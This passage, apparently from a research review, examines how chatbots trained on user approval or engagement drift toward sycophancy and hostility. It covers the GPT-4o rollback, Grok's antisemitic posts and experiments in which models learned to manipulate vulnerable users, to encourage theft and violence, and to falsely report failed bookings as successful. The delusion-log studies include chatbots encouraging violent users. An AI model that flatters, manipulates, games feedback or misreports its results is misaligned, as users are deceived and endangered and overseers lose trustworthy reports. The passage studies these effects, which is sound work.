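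The public's ratings alone did not produce this result. A reward model trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings matched the paid workers' judgements 80.7% of the time, and filtering out suspect users raised that only to 82.0%. A model trained on about 23,000 judgements by paid workers reached 88.8%, and adding the public's filtered ratings brought it to 89.2%. Most of the reliable feedback therefore came from Meta's paid workers, while the public mainly supplied the conversations they judged.

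Safety is more complicated. The researchers tested versions of the small bot on conversations that ranged from calm to very hostile:

| Version of the small bot | Safe replies in calm conversations | Safe replies in the most hostile ones | Replies rated good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 64.2% | 83.3% |
| Trained on sorted replies | 97.8% | 59.8% | 90.4% |
| Also trained to change the subject with one stock sentence | 100% | 99.4% | 39.7% |
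| Also trained on varied sentences, and on when not to use them | 100% | 99.6% | 90.4% |

Learning from good and bad replies made the bot more pleasant but no safer under attack. It became safer only when the researchers took conversations in which it had said something unsafe and wrote a tactful reply for it to learn instead, such as suggesting a change of subject. When that reply was always the same stock sentence, the bot overused it and became nearly useless. The researchers solved this by varying the sentence to mention the topic and by training the bot not to use it in harmless conversations. Hostile conversations thus became examples of when to be careful, much as Kim had planned for Luda.

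I would treat the 99.6% as an upper limit because the same safety software selected the unsafe replies for training and scored the results. Anything it tends to miss would have gone unnoticed both times.

The evidence that the full-size BlenderBot 3x is safer in challenging situations is also limited. Paid workers rated 94.4% of its replies as good, up from 85.3% for the older bot, and 0.4% as inappropriate, down from 1.3%. But the researchers had chosen conversations for this test that were already safe. In live use, the public marked 0.07% of its replies as inappropriate, compared with 0.15% for the older bot. These two figures come from 957 conversations in total, so they probably represent about a dozen replies.

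Even so, BlenderBot is the main example of a chatbot that improved by learning from the public. Roughly a quarter of its conversations were hostile, but training on the data still made it better. Meta achieved this by discarding the praise given in conversations with abusive users, paying people to judge quality and supplying better answers where the bot had failed, rather than by treating users' behaviour as approval. The researchers trained on data they had already collected, so the result doesn't show what would happen over years of continuous learning.

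### Chai's reward for keeping people talking

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with invented characters, took nearly the opposite approach and treated continued conversation as a sign of quality. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a reward model trained on labels derived automatically from users' behaviour, without paid judges. For each user message, the language model drafted several replies, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

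As in a feed, a ranker trained on engagement decides what the user sees. The language model supplies the candidate replies, and its parameters stay the same. In live tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the average conversation became up to 70% longer, and retention, the share of users who came back, rose by more than 30%.

Chai's users were ordinary people, not attackers, and the commercial gain was large. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can learn from signs of engagement to hold people's attention. The researchers did not measure hate or fear, so it provides no direct evidence about either. A conversation can run long because it is funny, romantic or frightening, and the reward model is not trained to favor any one of these over the others. The researchers also proposed to keep retraining both models in turn on the latest conversations, which would complete the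 loop because each version would learn from reactions to the one before.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

The best-documented case at a leading company began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI's unusually plain account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also lists among its faults "fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

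OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included more recent data and changes to memory.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Together, the company believes, they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI has not given the formula, but invented numbers can illustrate how this might happen. Suppose a man is furious with his sister and asks for help with a message that will end their relationship. One answer helps but suggests waiting a day, and another tells him he is right and sharpens the insults:

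| Invented scores | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total, thumbs weighted 0.5 | Total, thumbs weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests waiting | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Sharpens the insults | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.40 |

The main signal always scores the calmer answer higher. If the thumbs ratings have a weight above 0.75, however, they outweigh the main signal, and training pushes the model towards sharpening the insults. Even at a weight of 0.5, a separate change that incidentally added 0.15 to the score of agreeable answers would have the same effect, so two changes that each pass a test can still fail when combined.

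### Why the tests favoured it

Before launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people who had the old version. The new version did well. OpenAI measured success by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two answers people preferred and by how much they used the product, and a model trained to win approval will tend to do well on those measures. Facebook had the same problem when it judged changes to its feed by the interactions that the feed was already built to maximise.

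OpenAI's other automated tests also looked good, but none of its pre-launch checks measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

By Sunday, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later. Withdrawing the update this quickly, after four days, may have prevented a feedback loop. The ratings that shaped the update came from people using earlier versions, so anger could have built on itself only if OpenAI had trained another model on reactions to the sycophantic one.

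In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people come to regret flattery, but less so if the company inferred satisfaction from return visits, since angry users may come back too. In its longer account, from May 2025, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before every launch, to treat bad behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch even when user tests look good, and to let volunteers try some updates early. These plans are not evidence that the new process works.

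### Which change was to blame

OpenAI's account is an informed admission rather than the result of an experiment. The company said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift and that each of the changes "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither statement reports a comparison that could separate the causes. For that, OpenAI would have had to train several versions of the model, each with one change left out, and compare their answers to the same angry messages.

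OpenAI also gave no figures for anger, so we don't know how often the model made a quarrel worse, or whether angry users were more likely than others to press thumbs-up when it agreed with them. A general preference for agreement among users would be enough to explain what happened. The model would then have learned to agree with users whatever their mood, inflaming the angry ones without having learned anything specific to anger. Researchers have since used simulated users to test the effects of such rewards in isolation.

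### What companies may do with chats now

Training on users' conversations has become more common since Tay. By 2025, OpenAI used chats from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models unless the user switched this off. It excluded business customers' chats by default. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had not normally trained on consumers' chats, but in August 2025 it asked them to choose whether to allow it. Permission was on by default, and Anthropic said it would keep chats for up to five years if users agreed.

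Such policies state whether a company may use people's words, but they omit the training choices that matter most for the feedback loop. BlenderBot's results depended on these choices: whether the company trains on users' messages or only on the chatbot's replies, what it counts as a good reply, and whether it removes the angriest exchanges before training.

Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. The change would at first exclude the European Union, Britain and South Korea. A woman who asks the chatbot about burglaries in her street could then see more posts about crime, even if she has never lingered on one.

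## Laboratory experiments: training language models on approval or engagement

Controlled training runs can separate possible causes, which OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o update did not do. Researchers train copies of one model identically except for a single difference, such as whether the training rewards users' approval, and compare what the copies write. Most of these experiments use language models in place of users, partly because it would be unethical to let a chatbot learn by trial and error what to tell real people with addictions.

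### Training for a thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a chatbot learns when it is rewarded only for pleasing its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. They then trained it in rounds:

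1. The chatbot answered invented users, whose problems and backgrounds another language model had written.
2. A language model playing the user rated each answer from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest.
4. A training method called KTO made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the new version started the next round.

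Training stopped when the ratings levelled off. There were four settings. Some users described a temptation to a chatbot therapist, on one of twelve topics that included anger and violence. Some asked political questions that revealed liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right views. Some wanted advice about a risky step they hadn't yet taken, and others wanted help with a booking that always failed because of a technical error they couldn't see.

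Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The therapy chatbot encouraged violence, theft and drug use. When one invented user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell, the trained chatbot called her plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. The political model often agreed with users' views from the start, and it came to agree with even the most extreme ones. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

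The simulated users in the therapy setting rewarded support for whatever they were tempted to do, so the experiment assumes the first of the four links in the feedback loop. It tests whether training can find such a weakness and change the model's output to exploit it. The users' tastes never changed, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot makes people angrier and then learns from that anger.

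### Singling out the receptive users

Many people would dislike a therapist who encouraged them to hit someone. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users in the therapy setting reward good advice and a few reward such encouragement. The model received each user's background, and those of the receptive few described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these were only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else good advice.

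Some invented ratings show why training favours this:

| Chatbot's policy | Rating from receptive users (2%) | Rating from others (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always urges restraint | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Always encourages | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only receptive users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

The targeted policy scores best, but only by 0.1, so a company that looked at average ratings would hardly notice the change.

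The same trained model treated two kinds of user differently depending on what each kind had rewarded, so a general loss of good behaviour during training can't explain the result.

The word "gullible" might have been an unusually easy clue for the model, so the researchers tried others. In one version, receptive users liked red and the rest liked blue, and the model learned to use this difference. In another, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, and the model could tell them apart only by how they continued. In that version, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with receptive users and 20% of conversations with other users. A system that maximizes ratings can be expected to make some mistakes of this sort. With the invented ratings above, encouraging an unidentified user gives a higher expected rating whenever the chance that the user is receptive exceeds about 55%.

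In some tests, the model also wrote out its reasoning, which the researchers had not trained it to do. It nearly always justified harmful answers by appealing to the user's well-being. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answers, but it suggests that developers can't rely on a chatbot's stated motives to reveal the problem.

### Why safety data and filters fell short

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training, but the therapist model remained harmful even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data. The model did score better on published tests for sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had mostly failed to detect the problem in the first place. When only 2% of users were receptive, the trained model's scores matched the original's, probably because the tests contained few of the cues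 that triggered the harmful answers.

Filtering worked somewhat better. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and discard any in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, so that users' approval could no longer reward that behavior. This reduced harm in several settings. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about its failures and began avoiding bad ratings in a subtler way that the filter didn't block, by talking people out of booking. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

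In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce them. The examples that passed were borderline, and training on the best-rated of them apparently led the model to more harmful behavior. BlenderBot's developers had more success under hostile questioning when they replaced unsafe replies with better ones in the same conversations, which none of these filters did.

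The same harmful behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model. These models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, so we can't tell from the 2024 results how readily today's leading models would learn to manipulate vulnerable users. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) examines how to measure and detect such manipulation.

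### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two newer small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write for an audience rather than advise one person. The models wrote campaign statements based on real candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles, producing two versions of each. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different biographies, who each commented on both versions and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the model on the majority's choice, and in a second method also trained it to predict the comments.

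Afterwards, each trained model competed with its original version on 1,024 new candidates or articles, and GPT-4o checked both for harmful content. These are the results for the second method:

| Task and model | Contests won by trained model | Populist language, before and after | Harmful encouragement, before and after | Disinformation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | not measured | 5.7% → 7.2% |
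| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | not measured | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | not measured | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | not measured | 1.0% → 1.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, or from about 17 posts to 49. Their reported 16.3% rise in harmful encouragement amounts to about three more posts in a thousand. Llama's disinformation fell even though its posts became more popular, so a model can win an audience without becoming less truthful. Disinformation here also includes small errors, such as a trained model's statement that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. The simulated readers apparently had no way to check this, but real readers might look it up and object.

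The increase in populist language is smaller but more relevant to hostility. In one example, the model's statement presented the candidate as a "defender of our Constitution" before training, but attacked "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution" afterward. El and Zou counted such language as harmful because it often involves dividing society into "us" and "them" and looking for scapegoats.

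They then repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and where they lived. Populist language rose again for both models and both training methods, by 14% to 25% of its starting level. Election disinformation was unchanged on average, and harmful encouragement fell slightly. The finding about populism therefore held up better than the more widely quoted findings about falsehood.

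It is less clear how much of the increase came from the audience's choices, because further training of any kind can change a model's behaviour. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, but not with copies trained on randomly chosen statements. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) does support the general direction of their result. It found that using language models to make news more engaging tends to make it more polarizing too, and it explored ways to pursue engagement while limiting the slant.

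### Feeding a model popular posts

A model can also learn from engagement without receiving any reward, if a developer trains it on posts that did well online. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four small models with posts from Twitter. The "junk" posts were short and had more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total, while the control posts were long and had none. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens (words and word fragments). The models trained on each set then received the same brief training in following instructions.

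The researchers measured personality with multiple-choice questions about how to act in everyday situations. These are the scores out of 100 for one of the models, Llama 3 8B:

| Trait | No posts | Control posts only | Half junk | Junk only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 29.4 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 24.0 | 47.0 |
| Machiavellianism (readiness to manipulate others) | 17.8 | 23.7 | 31.0 | 33.0 |
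| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 68.0 | 64.3 |

Training on the control posts, which nobody had engaged with, raised the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, about half of the total rise shown in the last column. The score also didn't rise steadily with the share of junk, since a model trained on half junk scored lower than one trained on none. These scores describe which answers a model picks in a questionnaire, and a high score doesn't mean that the model would insult a user or show hostility to a group.

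The experiment also combined popularity with length. When Xing and colleagues separated them, popular posts harmed the model's reasoning more, but short posts had a much larger effect on whether it obeyed harmful instructions. On a test of such instructions, training on short posts instead of long ones raised the risk score by 28.6 points, while training on popular posts instead of unpopular ones raised it by 6.4. The researchers did not report personality scores for this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the personality change came from popularity.

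A second definition of junk, closer to content that plays on alarm, covered clickbait, exaggerated claims and conspiracy theories, regardless of popularity. Training on these posts generally had smaller and less consistent effects than training on short, popular ones.

The researchers could only partly repair the damaged model. They trained it on up to 50,000 examples of following instructions, with almost five times as many tokens as the junk. This helped more than further training on ordinary web text, but the best repaired versions still trailed the original by 17.3 percentage points on science questions, 9 on tasks with long texts and 17.4 on the test of harmful instructions. Detailed criticism from a stronger model made the damaged model less likely to skip steps in its reasoning, but the damaged model's own criticism made its answers worse. These repair figures do not cover the personality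 scores.

### Real users and the heart button

Meta has run a controlled experiment with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that people can add to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot, a "love" reaction. They trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight of this prediction. All three had the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), and each version then answered at least a million messages from randomly assigned users:

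| Weight on hearts | Change in love reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase is a rise from 1 to about 1.28 per thousand replies. But the users were real and the reward was the only planned difference, so this is the best evidence here that training on approval can change a large deployed chatbot.

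The chatbot mainly became more cheerful, but the most heavily trained version also began saying goodbye when the user wasn't leaving, sometimes in several replies in a row. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and past replies containing "bye" had received hearts twice as often as the average reply. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

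The chatbot drifted towards affection, which suggests that the choice of signal matters a great deal. But Han and colleagues also found that users seldom reward a refusal, even a proper one, so the reward model sometimes gave refusals lower scores. Both versions became somewhat less safe in the company's own tests. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a user may be upset about someone else. The researchers didn't report whether the chatbot sided with angry users more often.

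Meta's later work relied less on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team repeatedly released a model, collected new conversations and trained the next version partly on them. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, with gains of up to 19.4% in engagement depth. Signals from users were noisy, so the main reward came from trained judges who compared replies. Of the user signals it tried, the team kept only predictions of whether a person would give a thumbs-up and whether they would keep chatting, and used these to select training examples.

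This is a working feedback loop between users and chatbots over many months. But as with Chai, the engagement figures don't show why people kept talking.

### A loop from people to a machine and back

The experiments so far measured how real or simulated people change a model. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) also measured how the changed model affected people.

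Fifty participants each saw 100 groups of twelve faces for half a second at a time and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" 53.08% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements. The network then classified 65.33% of new groups as "more sad", although only half of them were sadder.

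Fifty new people then did the task. Working alone after some practice, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Next, they gave an answer to each group of faces, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their initial answers gradually moved toward the network's. "More sad" averaged 56.3% over the whole session and reached 61.44% in the final part, a bias of more than eleven percentage points, compared with about three in the earlier group of people.

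The network exaggerated the bias because people's judgements were inconsistent. Glickman and Sharot showed this by training it on other sets of labels. When the labels were accurate except for a 3-point tilt towards sadness, the network's bias was also 3 points. When the labels were random with the same tilt, it called every group sad. If the faces give no clue to the label, always picking the more common label gives the most correct answers. Sorting posts by predicted engagement can magnify small differences in a similar way.

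When human participants took the network's place and learned from the first group's answers, they chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, hardly more than that group. The people who then saw these answers did not become significantly more biased. The network influenced people less when the researchers described it as another person, though they still became more biased.

The loop can also improve judgement. In a separate task with moving dots, people who saw an accurate algorithm's answers became more accurate. A biased algorithm influenced them just as strongly, but they thought it had influenced them less.

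Glickman and Sharot measured one full cycle of the feedback loop. They didn't retrain the network on the last group's answers, so they can't say whether the bias would have grown further or levelled off in a second cycle. They also didn't test how long the effect lasted. The participants judged sadness in strangers' faces, which is very different from feeling hatred or fear, and the experiment didn't reward the network for holding their attention.

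### How well simulated users stand in for angry ones

A simulated audience can respond to hostility differently from a real one. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined a social network whose users are language models. Among accounts that posted toxic messages, 80% received slightly more engagement on their other posts, while the remaining 20% received far more on the toxic ones. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), the models produced toxic text when researchers showed them comments by the people they were imitating. El and Zou instead gave their simulated audience biographies or demographic details, so it may have been politer than real voters. If so, their experiment could understate how much voters reward hostility.

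The idea that real people reward flattery has better support. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic answers made people trust and prefer a chatbot, but also made them less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel. This makes the receptive users in Williams and colleagues' experiment more believable, though it doesn't show how many people would approve of encouragement to violence. El and Zou checked their method with real people only for sales pitches. People preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56.2% of comparisons, close to the simulated result, but a preference for livelier advertising is poor evidence that people would also prefer political attacks.

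The runs were also short. El and Zou trained on each example once. Williams and colleagues used conversations of one or two exchanges because training on up to ten was unstable and did not make the models' behaviour more harmful. A person's anger at a neighbour may develop over weeks of conversation, which neither experiment could reproduce.

Only some of the results directly concern hostility. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot to encourage angry and violent users and to agree with extremists, although their main results combine anger with topics such as overspending and smoking. El and Zou found more populist attacks on opponents. The false bookings, invented death tolls and unwanted goodbyes show that models exploit a faulty reward, but involve falsehood or flattery rather than hostility. The personality scores are harder to classify. Glickman and Sharot's results concern the perception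 of sadness.

None of these experiments measured whether users' fear brought a model more reward. Chai and Meta both used continued conversation as a training signal, and a frightened person may well keep talking. Researchers could test what a chatbot learns from that by training one copy on conversations with frightened users and another on equally long conversations with calm users, then comparing their replies to the same worried message.

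## Conversation studies: hostility and fear picked up without retraining

A chatbot can also pick up a user's hostility or fear within minutes through in-context adaptation, which requires no further training. Suppose the man who fears the family next door writes that he heard them whispering outside his flat. The chatbot replies that this must be unsettling and asks what else he has noticed. He listens harder that evening, hears more and reports it. The chatbot's next reply builds on both his suspicions and its own earlier sympathetic reply. A saved memory can carry the same tone into the next day's conversation.

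### Grok in July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok answers users in public on X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours. Outdated code in the update had left Grok open to influence from users' posts, including extremist ones.

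xAI experimented with Grok's written instructions and traced the fault to three of them, according to a company explanation that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". xAI said these instructions made Grok reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought out, including hate speech in the same thread, and that the instruction about tone in particular led it to go along with earlier posts when it should have refused. Since a thread on X can have many writers, one person's hate speech could affect Grok's answer to somebody else.

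xAI began blocking hate speech before Grok could post it. It then removed the outdated code and, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports, reorganised the whole system to prevent further abuse. The company described the fault as independent of the underlying language model. If training had put the hostility into the model's parameters, deleting old code would not have taken it out.

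This is xAI's own account, and the company has reason to blame old code rather than its model. The model mattered too, because a different one might have refused to praise Hitler even with the same instructions. Elon Musk came close to admitting this when he wrote, in a post quoted by PolitiFact, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Grok later wrote that the code had made it an "unwitting echo for extremist posts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. That description is fair, but a chatbot's remarks about its own code are not evidence of what the code did.

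### Do chatbots return insults?

Grok had instructions to match its users' tone. It is less clear how often chatbots without such instructions answer hostility with hostility, because the largest study measured only how users behaved. Zeng (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,000 English conversations for insults, threats and attempts to force a model to break its rules. Users mostly tried to force the model in their first message, while insults and threats built up as a session went on.

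For 20 of 23 models, a user's next message was more likely to be hostile after the chatbot apologised. Chatbots usually apologise when something has gone wrong, so the failure may have annoyed people more than the apology did. The models that apologised most also received less hostility overall. Some models received 13 times as much hostility as others, but Zeng attributes this mainly to the kind of user each model attracted, since the gap was already wide in people's opening messages.

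A chatbot can also produce a toxic reply because it is following the user's instructions. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) examines what led to the most toxic message in a conversation. In one example, a user calmly asks the chatbot to play an arrogant 20-year-old who enjoys bullying people. The request scores 0.1 for toxicity and the chatbot's reply scores 0.6. Software that counted such replies as retaliation would misidentify their cause.

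*No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes something closer to a loop, a "downward spiral" in which rude messages to chatbots get less useful answers, which can make users ruder still. This was the researchers' impression from their own chatbot use, which led them to design an experiment. The spiral also involves less useful answers, which are not the same as hostile ones.

### Two-way paranoia

There is more research on fear, mostly in studies of delusions. Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) argue that something similar can happen with a chatbot. Chatbots tend to agree and to adapt to the conversation, and people tend to favour whatever supports their existing beliefs. A lonely person may have nobody to question the beliefs that result.

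They tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing both the user and the chatbot. In their example, the user suspects that colleagues left him out of lunch on purpose. The simulated users differed in how paranoid they were initially, and the chatbot used one of six conversational styles, from encouraging paranoia to asking questions. Another copy of the model rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Paranoia in the user's message predicted paranoia in the reply, with a coefficient of 0.45, and paranoia in the reply predicted paranoia in the user's next message, with a coefficient of 0.37.

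If we read those coefficients as points on the scale, one extra point of paranoia in the user's message adds 0.45 points to the reply, which then adds about 0.17 points to the user's next message. This effect would fade on its own, so suspicion can keep growing only if something else sustains it, such as each side building on what it has already written.

The researchers had told some of the chatbots to encourage paranoia, so the simulation doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini does this by default. It also can't show how a frightened person would respond. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) also objects to the label, because in a classic *folie à deux* a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone who isn't psychotic, and a chatbot is not a psychotic person. It adds that we don't know what most of the people in the reported cases would be diagnosed with.

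### How agreement alone can mislead a careful reasoner

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model in which even a user who reasons perfectly from what she is told can become certain of something false.

Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that a vaccine is dangerous, when it is actually safe. In each round she voices an opinion, and the more strongly she believes something, the more often she says it. The chatbot has two facts, each with a 40% chance of pointing towards danger and a 60% chance of pointing towards safety. An impartial chatbot mentions one at random. A sycophantic one mentions whichever best supports what she has just said, and may make it up.

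She assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each alarming fact multiplies the odds she gives to the vaccine being dangerous by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5. Twelve more alarming facts than reassuring ones will make her over 99% sure that the vaccine is dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Users hardly ever became that sure of the falsehood with an impartial chatbot, but half of them did with one that was always sycophantic. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was higher than with an impartial chatbot.

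Stopping the chatbot from inventing facts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When the simulated user voices alarm, a truthful sycophant choosing between two facts can find an alarming one 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), whereas a random choice would alarm her only 40% of the time. Simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic were also less likely to be misled, but some still were. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot, though, and a doctor or a sensible friend could break the spiral.

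### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and others answered a public survey or came through journalists. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the study can show what happens in a spiral but not how often spirals occur. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, the model whose 2025 update OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy.

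Fear of being watched was a theme for only three of the 19 users, while invented scientific theories and the belief that the chatbot was conscious were each a theme for nine. But believing that the chatbot was conscious could lead to fear and hostility. Some users worried that the company would erase "their" chatbot. One man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge if he still wanted to.

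The researchers confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about others. The chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of them and encouraged it in 33.3%. (One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, which may be the discouragement figure used by mistake.) These are the most direct figures here on how chatbots respond to a user's hostility, but they come from a small number of messages in extreme cases.

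Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used nearly the same logs to ask who influences whom. Software marked each message as endorsing a delusion or not, and a statistical model estimated how much earlier marked messages raised the odds of later ones:

| Influence | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message | Turns until half the effect of one message is gone |
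|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | × 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Chatbot on user | × 1.5 | 0.8 |
| User on their own later messages | × 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | × 3.0 | 2.5 |

A user's delusional message had the strongest immediate effect, but the effect faded within a reply or two. Over a whole conversation, the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies mattered most. That consistency may keep a spiral going when the exchange between user and chatbot would otherwise die away.

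A version of the model in which chatbots did not affect users fitted the logs much worse. But the order of messages can't prove cause and effect, because a conversation that stays on one strange subject for hours would also look like a chatbot influencing itself. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point out that it would be unethical to provoke long delusions in an experiment.

### When chatbots push back

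Chatbots can also recognise growing fear and try to interrupt it. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models in late 2025. The messages came from an invented man who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and who grew steadily more suspicious of technology. Four trained raters judged when each model began to treat this as a possible mental health problem:

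| Model | First day it raised a mental health problem | First day it advised using the chatbot less |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | never |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | never |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | never | never |

The researchers thought Claude Haiku 4.5 medicalised the man's experiences too early, when they were still mild. GPT-5.1 recognised the problem but kept offering itself as his helper. Each model went through the script only once, and the man's next message was the same whatever the model had written. The study therefore covers only the chatbot's half of the feedback loop and can't show whether any of this advice would have calmed him.

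In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user respond to the chatbot in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. On the ordinary ChatGPT website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much flattery, escalation and other harmful behaviour as GPT-5. GPT-4o suggested outside help mostly near the beginning, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation got worse. But GPT-5 still flattered the user in nearly every reply. These results go out of date quickly. In August 2025, the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI offers to programmers showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, but by October the balance had reversed.

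The same long, frightening conversation can make one model more cautious and lead another to imitate it. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested five models on an invented conversation in which the user comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. They tested each model at the first message, after 50 turns and, as 404 Media reports, after all 116. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to get worse as the conversation grew, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly.

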